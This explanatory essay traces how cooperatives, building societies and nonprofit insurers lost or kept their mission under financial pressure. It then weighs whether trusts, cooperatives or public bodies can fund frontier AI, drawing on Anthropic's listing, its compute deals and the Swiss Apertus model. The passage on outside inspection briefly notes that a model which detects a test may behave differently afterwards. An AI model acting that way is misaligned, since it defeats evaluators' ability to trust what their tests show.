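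Mirabel's result doesn't make ownership irrelevant, since worker ownership may help a firm gather more resources before it opens. Boone and Özcan's study of American bio-ethanol producers from 1978 to 2015 supports this idea. They found that cooperatives outlived corporations if, among other conditions, their founding investment was large. They argue that members who invest a lot at the start are more committed, which makes it easier for them to make decisions together.

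None of these studies suggests that cooperatives are especially fragile. Burdín concludes that a high failure rate can hardly explain why worker-managed firms are so rare. A more likely reason is that they are hard to start, because workers seldom have much capital and lenders may hesitate to finance a firm they cannot control.

### Whether cooperatives turn into ordinary companies

A cooperative could also survive but remain a cooperative only in name. According to the degeneration theory, which goes back to the British social reformers Sidney and Beatrice Webb, competition forces cooperatives either to fail or to copy the organisation and priorities of capitalist firms. Errasti, Bretos and colleagues (2018) describe the later stages of degeneration, in which a small group takes control, profit becomes the main aim, and hired employees gradually replace the members.

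Members have a financial reason to replace departing members with hired employees. Suppose ten members share £500,000 a year equally, and one retires. If a new member takes the job, everyone still gets £50,000. If the cooperative instead hires an employee for £40,000, the nine remaining members get about £51,100 each. Once employees hold five of the ten jobs, the other five members get £60,000 each. Members never have to openly abandon the cooperative's principles, because each decision is only about filling a vacancy.

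In Uruguay, a worker cooperative keeps its tax advantages only if it has no more than one permanent non-member employee for every five members. Burdín checked whether the surviving cooperatives had lasted by exceeding this limit, and found that excluding those whose average ratio exceeded the limit barely changed the result. The rule is a good example of one outsiders can enforce, because an inspector only has to count members and employees.

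Case studies also contradict the strong version of the theory. *Patterns of Cooperative Management* (Cornforth, 1995) followed four fairly successful British worker cooperatives as they grew and gave managers more specialised jobs, and concluded that degeneration is not inevitable. Among dozens of democratic enterprises studied over the past fifty years, about 64% either resisted degeneration or recovered from it, fewer than 10% degenerated completely, and the rest showed mixed tendencies. These figures probably overstate how well cooperatives do, because researchers are more likely to study firms that last. *Worker cooperative 'regeneration'* (Garcia and McLachlan, 2025) examines how cooperatives recover within Brazil's Landless Rural Workers Movement, a political movement whose support an isolated firm would not have.

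Mondragon, a federation of worker cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country, is the largest test. Researchers who closely studied nine of its enterprises found that none had fully degenerated, although six showed some signs of it. Several Mondragon cooperatives expanded abroad by buying or founding ordinary companies, whose employees worked for the members without becoming members themselves. The members had to choose between growing this way and losing ground to multinational competitors.

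Despite its growth, Fagor Electrodomésticos, the appliance manufacturer that developed from Mondragon's first cooperative, sought protection from its creditors in 2013. The other cooperatives had already given it a lot of financial help and refused to provide more. Mondragon found many of Fagor's members jobs in other cooperatives or helped them retire early. Employees of the foreign subsidiaries, who were hired on ordinary terms rather than as members, had no claim to such help. Because each cooperative was a separate business and could refuse further help, Fagor's failure did not bring down the whole federation.

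### How a law unlocked the building societies

A building society takes in savings and lends the money to people buying homes. Its savers and borrowers are its members, and by tradition each has one vote. The first societies closed once every member had a house, but the later "permanent" ones carried on for generations. By the mid-1990s, they had built up reserves of about £16 billion.

In *Mutuality and Corporate Governance*, Cook, Deakin and Hughes (2001) give the best account of what happened to this money. They favour mutual ownership (ownership by an organisation's customers), and they had financial support from the Building Societies Association and one building society. Their description of the law doesn't depend on that preference, but their evidence on performance should be read with more caution.

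Before 1986, members were owners mainly in theory. They could dissolve a society and divide the surplus, but one route required the signatures of three-quarters of the members, together holding two-thirds of the shares. In practice, societies closed only when they failed and merged with a stronger one. This worked like an asset lock, although no rule permanently dedicated the reserves to a purpose.

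The *Building Societies Act 1986* made it easier for building societies to give up mutual ownership. A society could become a company if a majority of the borrowers who voted and three-quarters of the savers who voted approved. At least 20% of eligible savers had to vote, and this threshold later rose to 50%. Selling the society to an existing company was harder, because half of all eligible savers, or the holders of 90% of the shares by value, had to vote in favour. Few people expected more than a handful of societies to use these powers.

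To discourage people from joining a society just for the payout, Parliament had reserved certain rights to shares for members of at least two years' standing. But when Abbey National prepared to convert in 1989, a judge interpreted the restriction so narrowly that the society could also give free shares to newer members. Anyone with £100 to deposit could now hope for a share of the reserves that earlier generations had built up, and newspapers called those who joined for this purpose carpetbaggers.

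### A member's arithmetic

Members who voted to convert their building society got an immediate payout but might get worse interest rates later. A 1999 KPMG survey found that the gap between the rates charged to borrowers and paid to savers was about half a percentage point smaller at building societies than at large commercial lenders. If conversion widened the gap by that amount and the change were split evenly, savers would earn a quarter of a point less and borrowers would pay a quarter of a point more.

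Bradford & Bingley's members voted in 1999 expecting an average of £2,000 each. When the shares began trading in December 2000, the average payout was worth £610.

| Member | Cost of worse rates per year | Time to use up £2,000 | Time to use up £610 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saver with £100 | 25p | 8,000 years | 2,440 years |
| Saver with £10,000 | £25 | 80 years | About 24 years |
| Borrower with a £60,000 mortgage | £150 | About 13 years | About 4 years |

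Cook and colleagues cite an estimate that a typical borrower would be worse off after four years. The saver with £100 had little chance of losing and could move the money elsewhere after collecting the shares. Voting against conversion also gave borrowers little protection. A borrower who lost the vote would still get the payout and then pay the higher rates, while future borrowers would pay those rates without having had a vote or a payout.

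CNNfn's *U.K. thrift set for $4B IPO* (1999) reports that more than 62% of the 1.5 million members who voted at Bradford & Bingley wanted to convert, against management's advice, but 60% of the borrowers who voted wanted to stay mutual. The result fell short of the legal requirement for conversion, but the board treated it as an instruction and began the process.

Carpetbaggers started only a minority of the conversions, though, and every earlier one had the support of the society's own board. When Lloyds Bank took over Cheltenham & Gloucester, the society's chief executive stood to receive share options worth four times his basic salary. One Bradford & Bingley director's pay rose from £87,698 in 1999 to £221,530 in 2000. Conversion also protected a society's managers from hostile takeover for five years. Both the members' windfall and the managers' ambitions favoured conversion, and no separate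 steward could veto it.

The boards argued publicly that a company could raise capital from shareholders, whereas a society had to rely on its profits and certain kinds of debt. That limit was real, but the societies that converted tended to have more capital than the others, and so more to hand out. After converting, they aimed to reduce their capital ratios instead of raising new money.

Letting members choose is defensible. The reserves came from the societies' dealings with their customers, and the government reasoned that owners should be free to change what they own. A £610 payout may also have been very useful to a family with little money. But the members who voted were only the latest of many generations of customers, and the law gave them the whole surplus.

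### What became of the ten that converted

Ten building societies became banks or joined one between 1989 and 2000, and the conversions from 1995 onwards took about two-thirds of the industry's assets out of mutual ownership. None of the ten survives as an independent bank, according to the Building Societies Association's *Mergers and conversions*. The dates below come from the association's history of each society.

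| Society | How it left mutual ownership | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | Became a bank, 1989 | Santander bought it in 2004 |
| Cheltenham & Gloucester | Lloyds took it over, 1995 | Became a Lloyds brand |
| National & Provincial | Abbey National took it over, 1996 | Stopped trading under its own name |
| Alliance & Leicester | Became a bank, 1997 | Santander bought it in October 2008 |
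| Halifax | Became a bank, 1997 | Merged into HBOS in 2001; Lloyds agreed to rescue HBOS in September 2008 |
| Woolwich | Became a bank, 1997 | Barclays bought it in 2000 |
| Bristol & West | Bank of Ireland took it over, 1997 | Sold its branches and savings business to a building society in 2005 |
| Northern Rock | Became a bank, 1997 | The government nationalised it in February 2008 |
| Birmingham Midshires | Halifax took it over, 1999 | Passed to Lloyds with Halifax |
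| Bradford & Bingley | Became a bank, 2000 | The government nationalised its mortgages in September 2008 and Abbey took over its savings |

Some of these takeovers were not caused by failure, and Woolwich or Abbey National might have argued that a larger bank could serve their customers better. Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley are harder to defend. In 2006, according to MPA, Northern Rock told a parliamentary inquiry that "mutual status does not encourage efficiency". The following year it suffered the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* blamed Northern Rock's directors for a "reckless business model" that relied too heavily on borrowing from financial markets.

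Northern Rock's customers had deposited only 31p for every pound it lent. A building society could not lawfully have funded itself this way, because it had to raise at least half of its money from its members. Bradford & Bingley moved in the same direction. Its savers' deposits covered 84% of its lending when it converted and 59% by the time the government stepped in, according to the journalist Gosling in *MPs first draft of banking crisis history*. It had also bought batches of risky mortgages from another lender.

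Conversion therefore brought in shareholders who would gain from faster growth and freed managers from a legal limit on how they could fund it. Because both changes happened at once, the history does not show the separate effect of each. A regulator could have imposed the same limit on all banks, whoever owned them, so the history supports the argument for outside law as much as the argument for mutual ownership.

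Some building societies that stayed mutual also made poor decisions. The West Bromwich Building Society bought mortgages from the same lender as Bradford & Bingley. Larger societies absorbed the Cheshire and the Derbyshire in December 2008, and most of the Dunfermline in March 2009. *The Relative Performance of UK Banks and Building Societies post-financial crisis* records the general view that building societies suffered, but less than shareholder-owned banks. When a society got into trouble, another mutual usually took over its business.

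The societies that stayed mutual also seem to have kept more of their original purpose, at least in the early years. In a 1999 magazine survey that compared 73 mortgage lenders over ten years, the 30 cheapest were all building societies. Building societies were also closing far fewer branches than banks. Both findings come from the period just after most of the conversions, when some societies were probably trying especially hard to show members that mutuality was worth keeping.

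### The defences that worked

At the height of the rush in 1997, Nationwide, soon to be the largest remaining society, was getting 25,000 applications for new accounts a day and had to stop accepting them, according to The Independent. To keep carpetbaggers out, some societies required a large opening deposit, which also excluded children and people with small savings. Others suspended the membership of suspected carpetbaggers. As few as 50 members could put a conversion to a vote, according to The Independent, until the law allowed societies to require more.

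Since 3 November 1997, the Nationwide building society has required nearly all new members to sign over any conversion payout to its charitable foundation. These members can still vote, but they have nothing to gain personally from voting to convert. Most other sizeable building societies copied the rule. It works like an asset lock applied to one member at a time, and it gets stronger as members who joined before it leave.

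If the clause decided Nationwide's 1998 vote, it came only just in time. Members rejected a stock market flotation by 50.8% to 49.2%, giving up about £2,000 each, according to The Irish Times' *Nationwide members back board and remain a mutual*. The motion would have passed if one voter in a hundred had switched sides, and a simple majority could be enough to make directors give in, as Bradford & Bingley's board soon showed. Most of those voting had joined before the clause and stood to receive the money, but about half of them turned it down, so self-interest did not decide every vote.

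Nationwide defeated a second attempt in 2001, and The Independent later described carpetbaggers as being in retreat. One society, Kent Reliance, then dropped its charity clause as unnecessary. In 2011 it transferred its business to a bank, OneSavings Bank. The missing clause may have played no part in that, since a charity clause protects a society from members who want a payout but does little to help one that needs capital.

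Some of the lost business has since returned to mutual ownership. Virgin Money bought the healthy part of Northern Rock, and Nationwide bought Virgin Money in 2024. Coventry Building Society took over the Co-operative Bank in 2025. But members who gave up a mutual in the 1990s could not restore it by vote alone, because somebody has to buy out the shareholders. READ-COOP's members can still close their cooperative and divide up its surplus, and that would be just as hard to reverse.

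### When American health insurers converted

American regulators handled a similar windfall differently when nonprofit health insurers and hospitals became for-profit businesses. Because these organisations had been nonprofits, no member could claim the reserves. Regulators insisted that the organisation's value stay devoted to charity, usually by passing to a new foundation.

The largest early case was Blue Cross of California, which moved most of its business into a for-profit company, WellPoint, in 1993. Its managers first offered charity far less than the business was worth. After pressure from the state and campaigners, the conversion created two health foundations in 1996 with a total of about $3 billion. The final amount depended heavily on how hard officials bargained.

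An official can also block a conversion, as Maryland's insurance commissioner did in 2003 when he stopped another Blue Cross insurer, CareFirst, from converting and selling itself to WellPoint. He concluded that the price was too low and objected to the large bonuses its executives would have received. A fair price is hard to establish before a company's shares have been traded, and the managers who know most about its value may hope to work for the buyer.

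Selling a nonprofit's business, even at a fair price, preserves its financial value but gives up control. California's two foundations could pay for clinics and research, but their role was not to run the insurer for its patients. OpenAI's abandoned plan of December 2024 would also have exchanged control for money. The building societies' members took the money for themselves, while the American public kept it, but in both cases the companies were no longer bound to their original purpose.

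### The Guardian and John Lewis

Two British organisations put their ownership in trust so that nobody could make this exchange. John Russell Scott gave up his family's ownership of the Manchester Guardian in 1936, when inheritance taxes might otherwise have forced a sale. The Scott Trust's central task was to keep the newspaper financially and editorially independent for ever. A change of legal form can weaken an organisation's purpose, as the building societies found, but when the trustees replaced the trust with a company, Scott Trust Limited, in 2008, its constitution kept the same purpose and forbade dividends.

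The lock covered The Guardian but not everything the trust owned. In December 2024 the trust agreed to sell The Observer, the Sunday newspaper it had owned since 1993, to Tortoise Media, a much younger and smaller company. Journalists at both papers went on strike over the sale, but they had no vote on it. The trustees could argue that the sale was consistent with their duty to The Guardian. Readers who thought the trust existed to protect both papers were mistaken, because its written purpose was narrower than that.

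The John Lewis Partnership, a British retailer, is held in a trust meant to benefit its staff. Its founder, John Spedan Lewis, placed the firm's assets in trust (Pradier, 2019) through two settlements, in 1929 and 1950. Employees can receive a share of the profits as a bonus, and they elect a council that can remove the chair. None of them owns a saleable share of the business, so they cannot sell it and have never faced the choice that Bradford & Bingley's members did.

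In 2023, after a year of heavy losses, the chair of the John Lewis Partnership, Sharon White, considered raising capital by selling a minority stake to an outside investor. This would have required changing the partnership's rules, and many partners feared that an investor would want profits that would otherwise go to them or back into the shops. The sale did not go ahead, and the partnership remained wholly in trust for its employees. It had to fund its recovery by cutting costs, borrowing, and going without the staff bonus.

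## Whether such organisations can pay for advanced AI

The John Lewis Partnership could recover without outside shareholders because a retailer in trouble can cut its spending. A leading AI developer that did the same would soon lose its lead. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as in the same months of 2025. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026), written by people who helped to train the Swiss public model Apertus, states that high capital costs and difficult engineering have largely restricted such work to private companies. If no nonprofit, cooperative or public body can raise enough money, an organisation bound to a purpose must either loosen its rules, as OpenAI did when it removed the caps on investors' returns, or fall behind.

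### What Anthropic has raised and agreed to spend

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Its stock market listing in November raised $81.3 billion, which The Paypers describes as a record. About $1.9 billion of this went to the seven founders, who sold more than 23 million of their own shares. The banks handling the sale then used an option to buy more shares, which brought the listing's total to $93.5 billion, according to *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). Anthropic also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

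Anthropic's future bills are much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* adds up the computing deals in the filing and gets $782–807 billion. That total includes payments Anthropic may be able to avoid. For example, from early 2027 it can end a SpaceXAI deal worth up to $120.5 billion with 90 days' notice. An earlier Reuters count, cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, came to at least $518 billion. Anthropic would owe about 80% of that, or more than $400 billion, whether or not it used the capacity.

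However, Anthropic has kept most of the money it raised. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used only about $9.4 billion of its capital in its first five years. Revenue from customers covered much of its other spending. A public developer that charged for its service, as READ-COOP does, could cover some of its costs the same way, but one that gave its models away would need money from taxpayers or donors instead. The next few years will also cost far more than the last five. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity.

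### What public bodies and nonprofits can spend

| | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computing bill | $8.95 billion | First half of 2026 |
| Anthropic's computing deals | About $800 billion, some of it avoidable | Mostly 2026 to 2036 |
| Seven planned EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion from governments and a hoped-for €20 billion from investors | From 2027 |
| Proposed "CERN for AI" | €30–35 billion | Three years |
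| Swiss AI Initiative, which includes Apertus | 20 million francs from the ETH Board, plus computing time and other funding | 2025 to 2028 |
| OpenAI as a nonprofit | $51 million | 2018 |

In 2018, its last full year without a for-profit arm, OpenAI spent about as much as Anthropic spent on computing each day in early 2026. The OpenAI Foundation is now far richer, but nearly all its wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so a nonprofit laboratory trying to compete with OpenAI could hardly rely on it for funding.

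The Swiss AI Initiative began with more than 10 million GPU hours, or hours of computing on the chips that train AI models, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. The body that oversees the federal universities provides its 20 million francs, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. EPFL and its partners estimate that training the larger version of Apertus took about 6 million GPU hours and 6.74 × 10²⁴ computing operations. That number of operations is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a fifteenth of the threshold in California's safety law.

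The Swiss team thinks it could repeat the training in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. At the same speed per GPU, training a model at California's threshold would occupy all 10,752 GPUs of that type in the Alps supercomputer for about 17 months, and other scientists need the machine too.

Europe's gigafactories would be much larger. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that each would have at least 100,000 chips. But Observator News' *UE a lansat un program de 30 mld. € pentru 7 gigafabrici*, citing Politico, gives 25,000 to 75,000 for the four smaller sites and up to 100,000 for the other three. If 100,000 chips like those in Alps worked together as efficiently as they do there, they could train the model at California's threshold in about 55 days.

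Funding for these sites is uncertain. The EU has reserved €1 billion and plans to add €4 billion from its next long-term budget. National governments would have to provide the rest of the public share, and private investors would have to put in twice as much as all the governments together. The EU expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and the sites should open within 18 months of signing contracts, according to *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026). If private developers' computing power keeps growing at close to its recent rate, a site planned in 2026 could be far behind by the time it opens.

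Governments could spend more if they chose to. The proposed "CERN for AI" would cost about $11.5–13.4 billion a year at July's exchange rate. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, a rate of nearly $12 billion a year. A group of governments could therefore have matched that part of Anthropic's spending, though not the $103 billion a year to come. Cost is a stronger objection to a single laboratory or cooperative than to governments, which are limited more by how much they are willing to spend and how quickly they can agree.

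### Selling shares without selling control

Anthropic's listing is good evidence that a company can raise money without selling control. Reuters reported in September that the founders would keep voting control on key matters (*Anthropic's IPO filings*, Business Standard). Investors still paid $83 a share in November, above the target range of $70 to $78. The price fell below $83 within a week, but technology shares were falling generally and buyers already knew the voting rules. Danish foundations similarly control Novo Nordisk and Maersk, although other investors own most of the shares.

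However, none of these investors accepted a cap on their profits. They may have trusted Anthropic's founders because the founders lose money when other shareholders do. Anthropic's trust has no financial stake, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. The listing therefore shows that investors will buy shares that give them no control over a company, but not that they would do so if stewards with no financial stake had the final say.

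Nonprofits and cooperatives have fewer options. A nonprofit has no shares to sell. A cooperative that charged €250 a share, as READ-COOP does, would need about 280 million members buying one share each to raise $81.3 billion.

Steward-owned and public AI organisations could both borrow. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes an arrangement in which a separate company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion. A government could back a cooperative's debt in the same way, but the cooperative would still need enough paying customers to cover the rent.

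### Pressure from suppliers, lenders and the share price

A company that keeps voting control out of investors' hands can still come under financial pressure. Anthropic's largest computing deals would cost $103 billion a year, or about $8.6 billion a month. If directors chosen by its trust delayed a new model for three months, the company would owe about $26 billion under those deals during the delay.

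Anthropic could keep selling its older models during a delay, so it would lose growth but not all of its revenue. Its cash in June and the proceeds of the listing came to more than $200 billion, enough to pay those bills for about two years. Its investors' money therefore gives it some freedom to be careful, but a long pause would be much harder. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for July to September at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, which would have to grow by half just to cover the five deals. Dario Amodei has said that "you go bankrupt" if you overestimate the speed of growth by a single year.

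Anthropic also depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its computing power, sell its models to their cloud customers and develop rival models. Their marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic warns investors that these companies can see its prices and might favour their own products. Google has also promised to invest another $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets, which gives Anthropic a reason to meet them even though Google has almost no votes. These arrangements could let suppliers put pressure on Anthropic, but they do not show that any supplier has pushed it to weaken its safety rules.

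Anthropic is trying to depend less on cloud providers such as Google and Amazon. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, it plans to lease computing capacity more directly while other companies provide the buildings and power. But Google, Amazon and Broadcom are among the companies offering it finance, so Anthropic may end up owing money to some of the providers it wants to buy less from.

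The share price can affect the trust indirectly. Fortune reports that Unilever overrode Ben & Jerry's independent directors after losing billions in market value. At Anthropic, a delay that lowered the share price would cost the founders and many employees money, and they are the people who can overrule the trustees.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its models safe and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure" (WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026)). According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, however, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will adopt most of its other proposals for slowing down only if the whole industry does. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI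 to speed up its own AI research. Investors bought their shares on that basis, so they have reason to object if Anthropic slows down alone.

Public ownership would replace these pressures with others. A public laboratory needs politicians to renew its budget, and the gigafactories' private investors will want a return. The EU has also signed letters of intent with the US chipmakers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, so its sites would depend on American technology. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, justifies the project partly by saying that access to foreign AI is not guaranteed (Blick's *Apertus 2.0*). A public model protects its users if a foreign company withdraws its service, but its developers would struggle to train the next version if they could not import more chips.

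### Whether a public body has to lead

Supporters of public and cooperative AI can reply that such a body does not need to build the most powerful models. It could run models that are some months behind, give researchers and the public access to AI, or inspect what private companies build.

The cheapest way to run a model is to download one whose developer publishes its weights. A hospital cooperative that did this could keep patients' data on its own computers, test the exact version it uses and refuse an update that performs worse. But it could not reliably tell from the weights what data the model was trained on, or rule out hidden behaviour. It would also depend on the developer to keep publishing new models.

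A public body that trains its own model, as Switzerland does, knows what went into it but may have to accept lower quality. Apertus, the Swiss model, has been downloaded more than four million times and has found practical uses. However, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that weaknesses on important tasks make it less competitive. The team is now training Apertus 2.0 for release in 2027, and Schlag says it will be the largest model the team's own infrastructure can handle. People who need better results will still use private models, and they can't find out whether those models are safe by checking Apertus.

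An organisation can provide access to computing time or to a finished service. The Swiss AI Initiative set aside 8.5 million GPU hours for large research projects in one round of grants, more than the main training run of Apertus used. University researchers can use that time to check whether a company's published safety method works on smaller models, but not whether it works on a frontier model that the company will not share. The provider may also know little about how others use what it supplies. Petersen notes in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* that EPFL does not operate the chatbot or manage its users' data.

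A government could instead pay for people to use a leading private model. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost Anthropic at most $640 million in computing in the first half of 2026, a small fraction of what it spent on research. Buying access would help people who cannot afford a subscription, but the government would have no control over how Anthropic trains Claude beyond what it could negotiate as a customer.

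Inspection does the most to address the risks of frontier models, and inspectors such as the UK's AI Security Institute do not have to build one. With enough access, inspectors can measure a model's dangerous abilities, try to defeat its safeguards and check the company's records to see whether it ran the tests it promised. They cannot test a model they do not know exists, and a model that detects a test may behave differently afterwards. They also need legal power to stop a release, but this would not let them make a company build something more useful to the public.

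Anthropic argues for staying at the frontier because safety research needs the most advanced models and because a careful developer that stops leaves the lead to others. The need for advanced models is a good argument for giving outside researchers access to them, which a law could require. The concern about leaving the lead to others also applies to a public laboratory. If it developed frontier models, it might set a better example, but it could not stop a careless rival and would face some of the same pressure to keep up. An inspector with legal powers could check every developer, including a public one.

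An organisation that wants to provide a reliable service has less need for the most advanced AI. The Swiss canton that translates confidential documents with Apertus needs accurate translations and control of its data more than it needs the best model for mathematics. But if private models become much better at translation too, its staff will be tempted to use them.

Training a modest model can also make public inspectors more capable. Coles and colleagues dealt with storage bottlenecks, faulty drivers and crashes while running thousands of GPUs together. Internet providers once mistook the project's traffic for a cyberattack when it was checking whether websites allowed AI training. Engineers who have solved such problems can better judge a company's explanation of what went wrong in its own training, even if their model is much less powerful than the company's.
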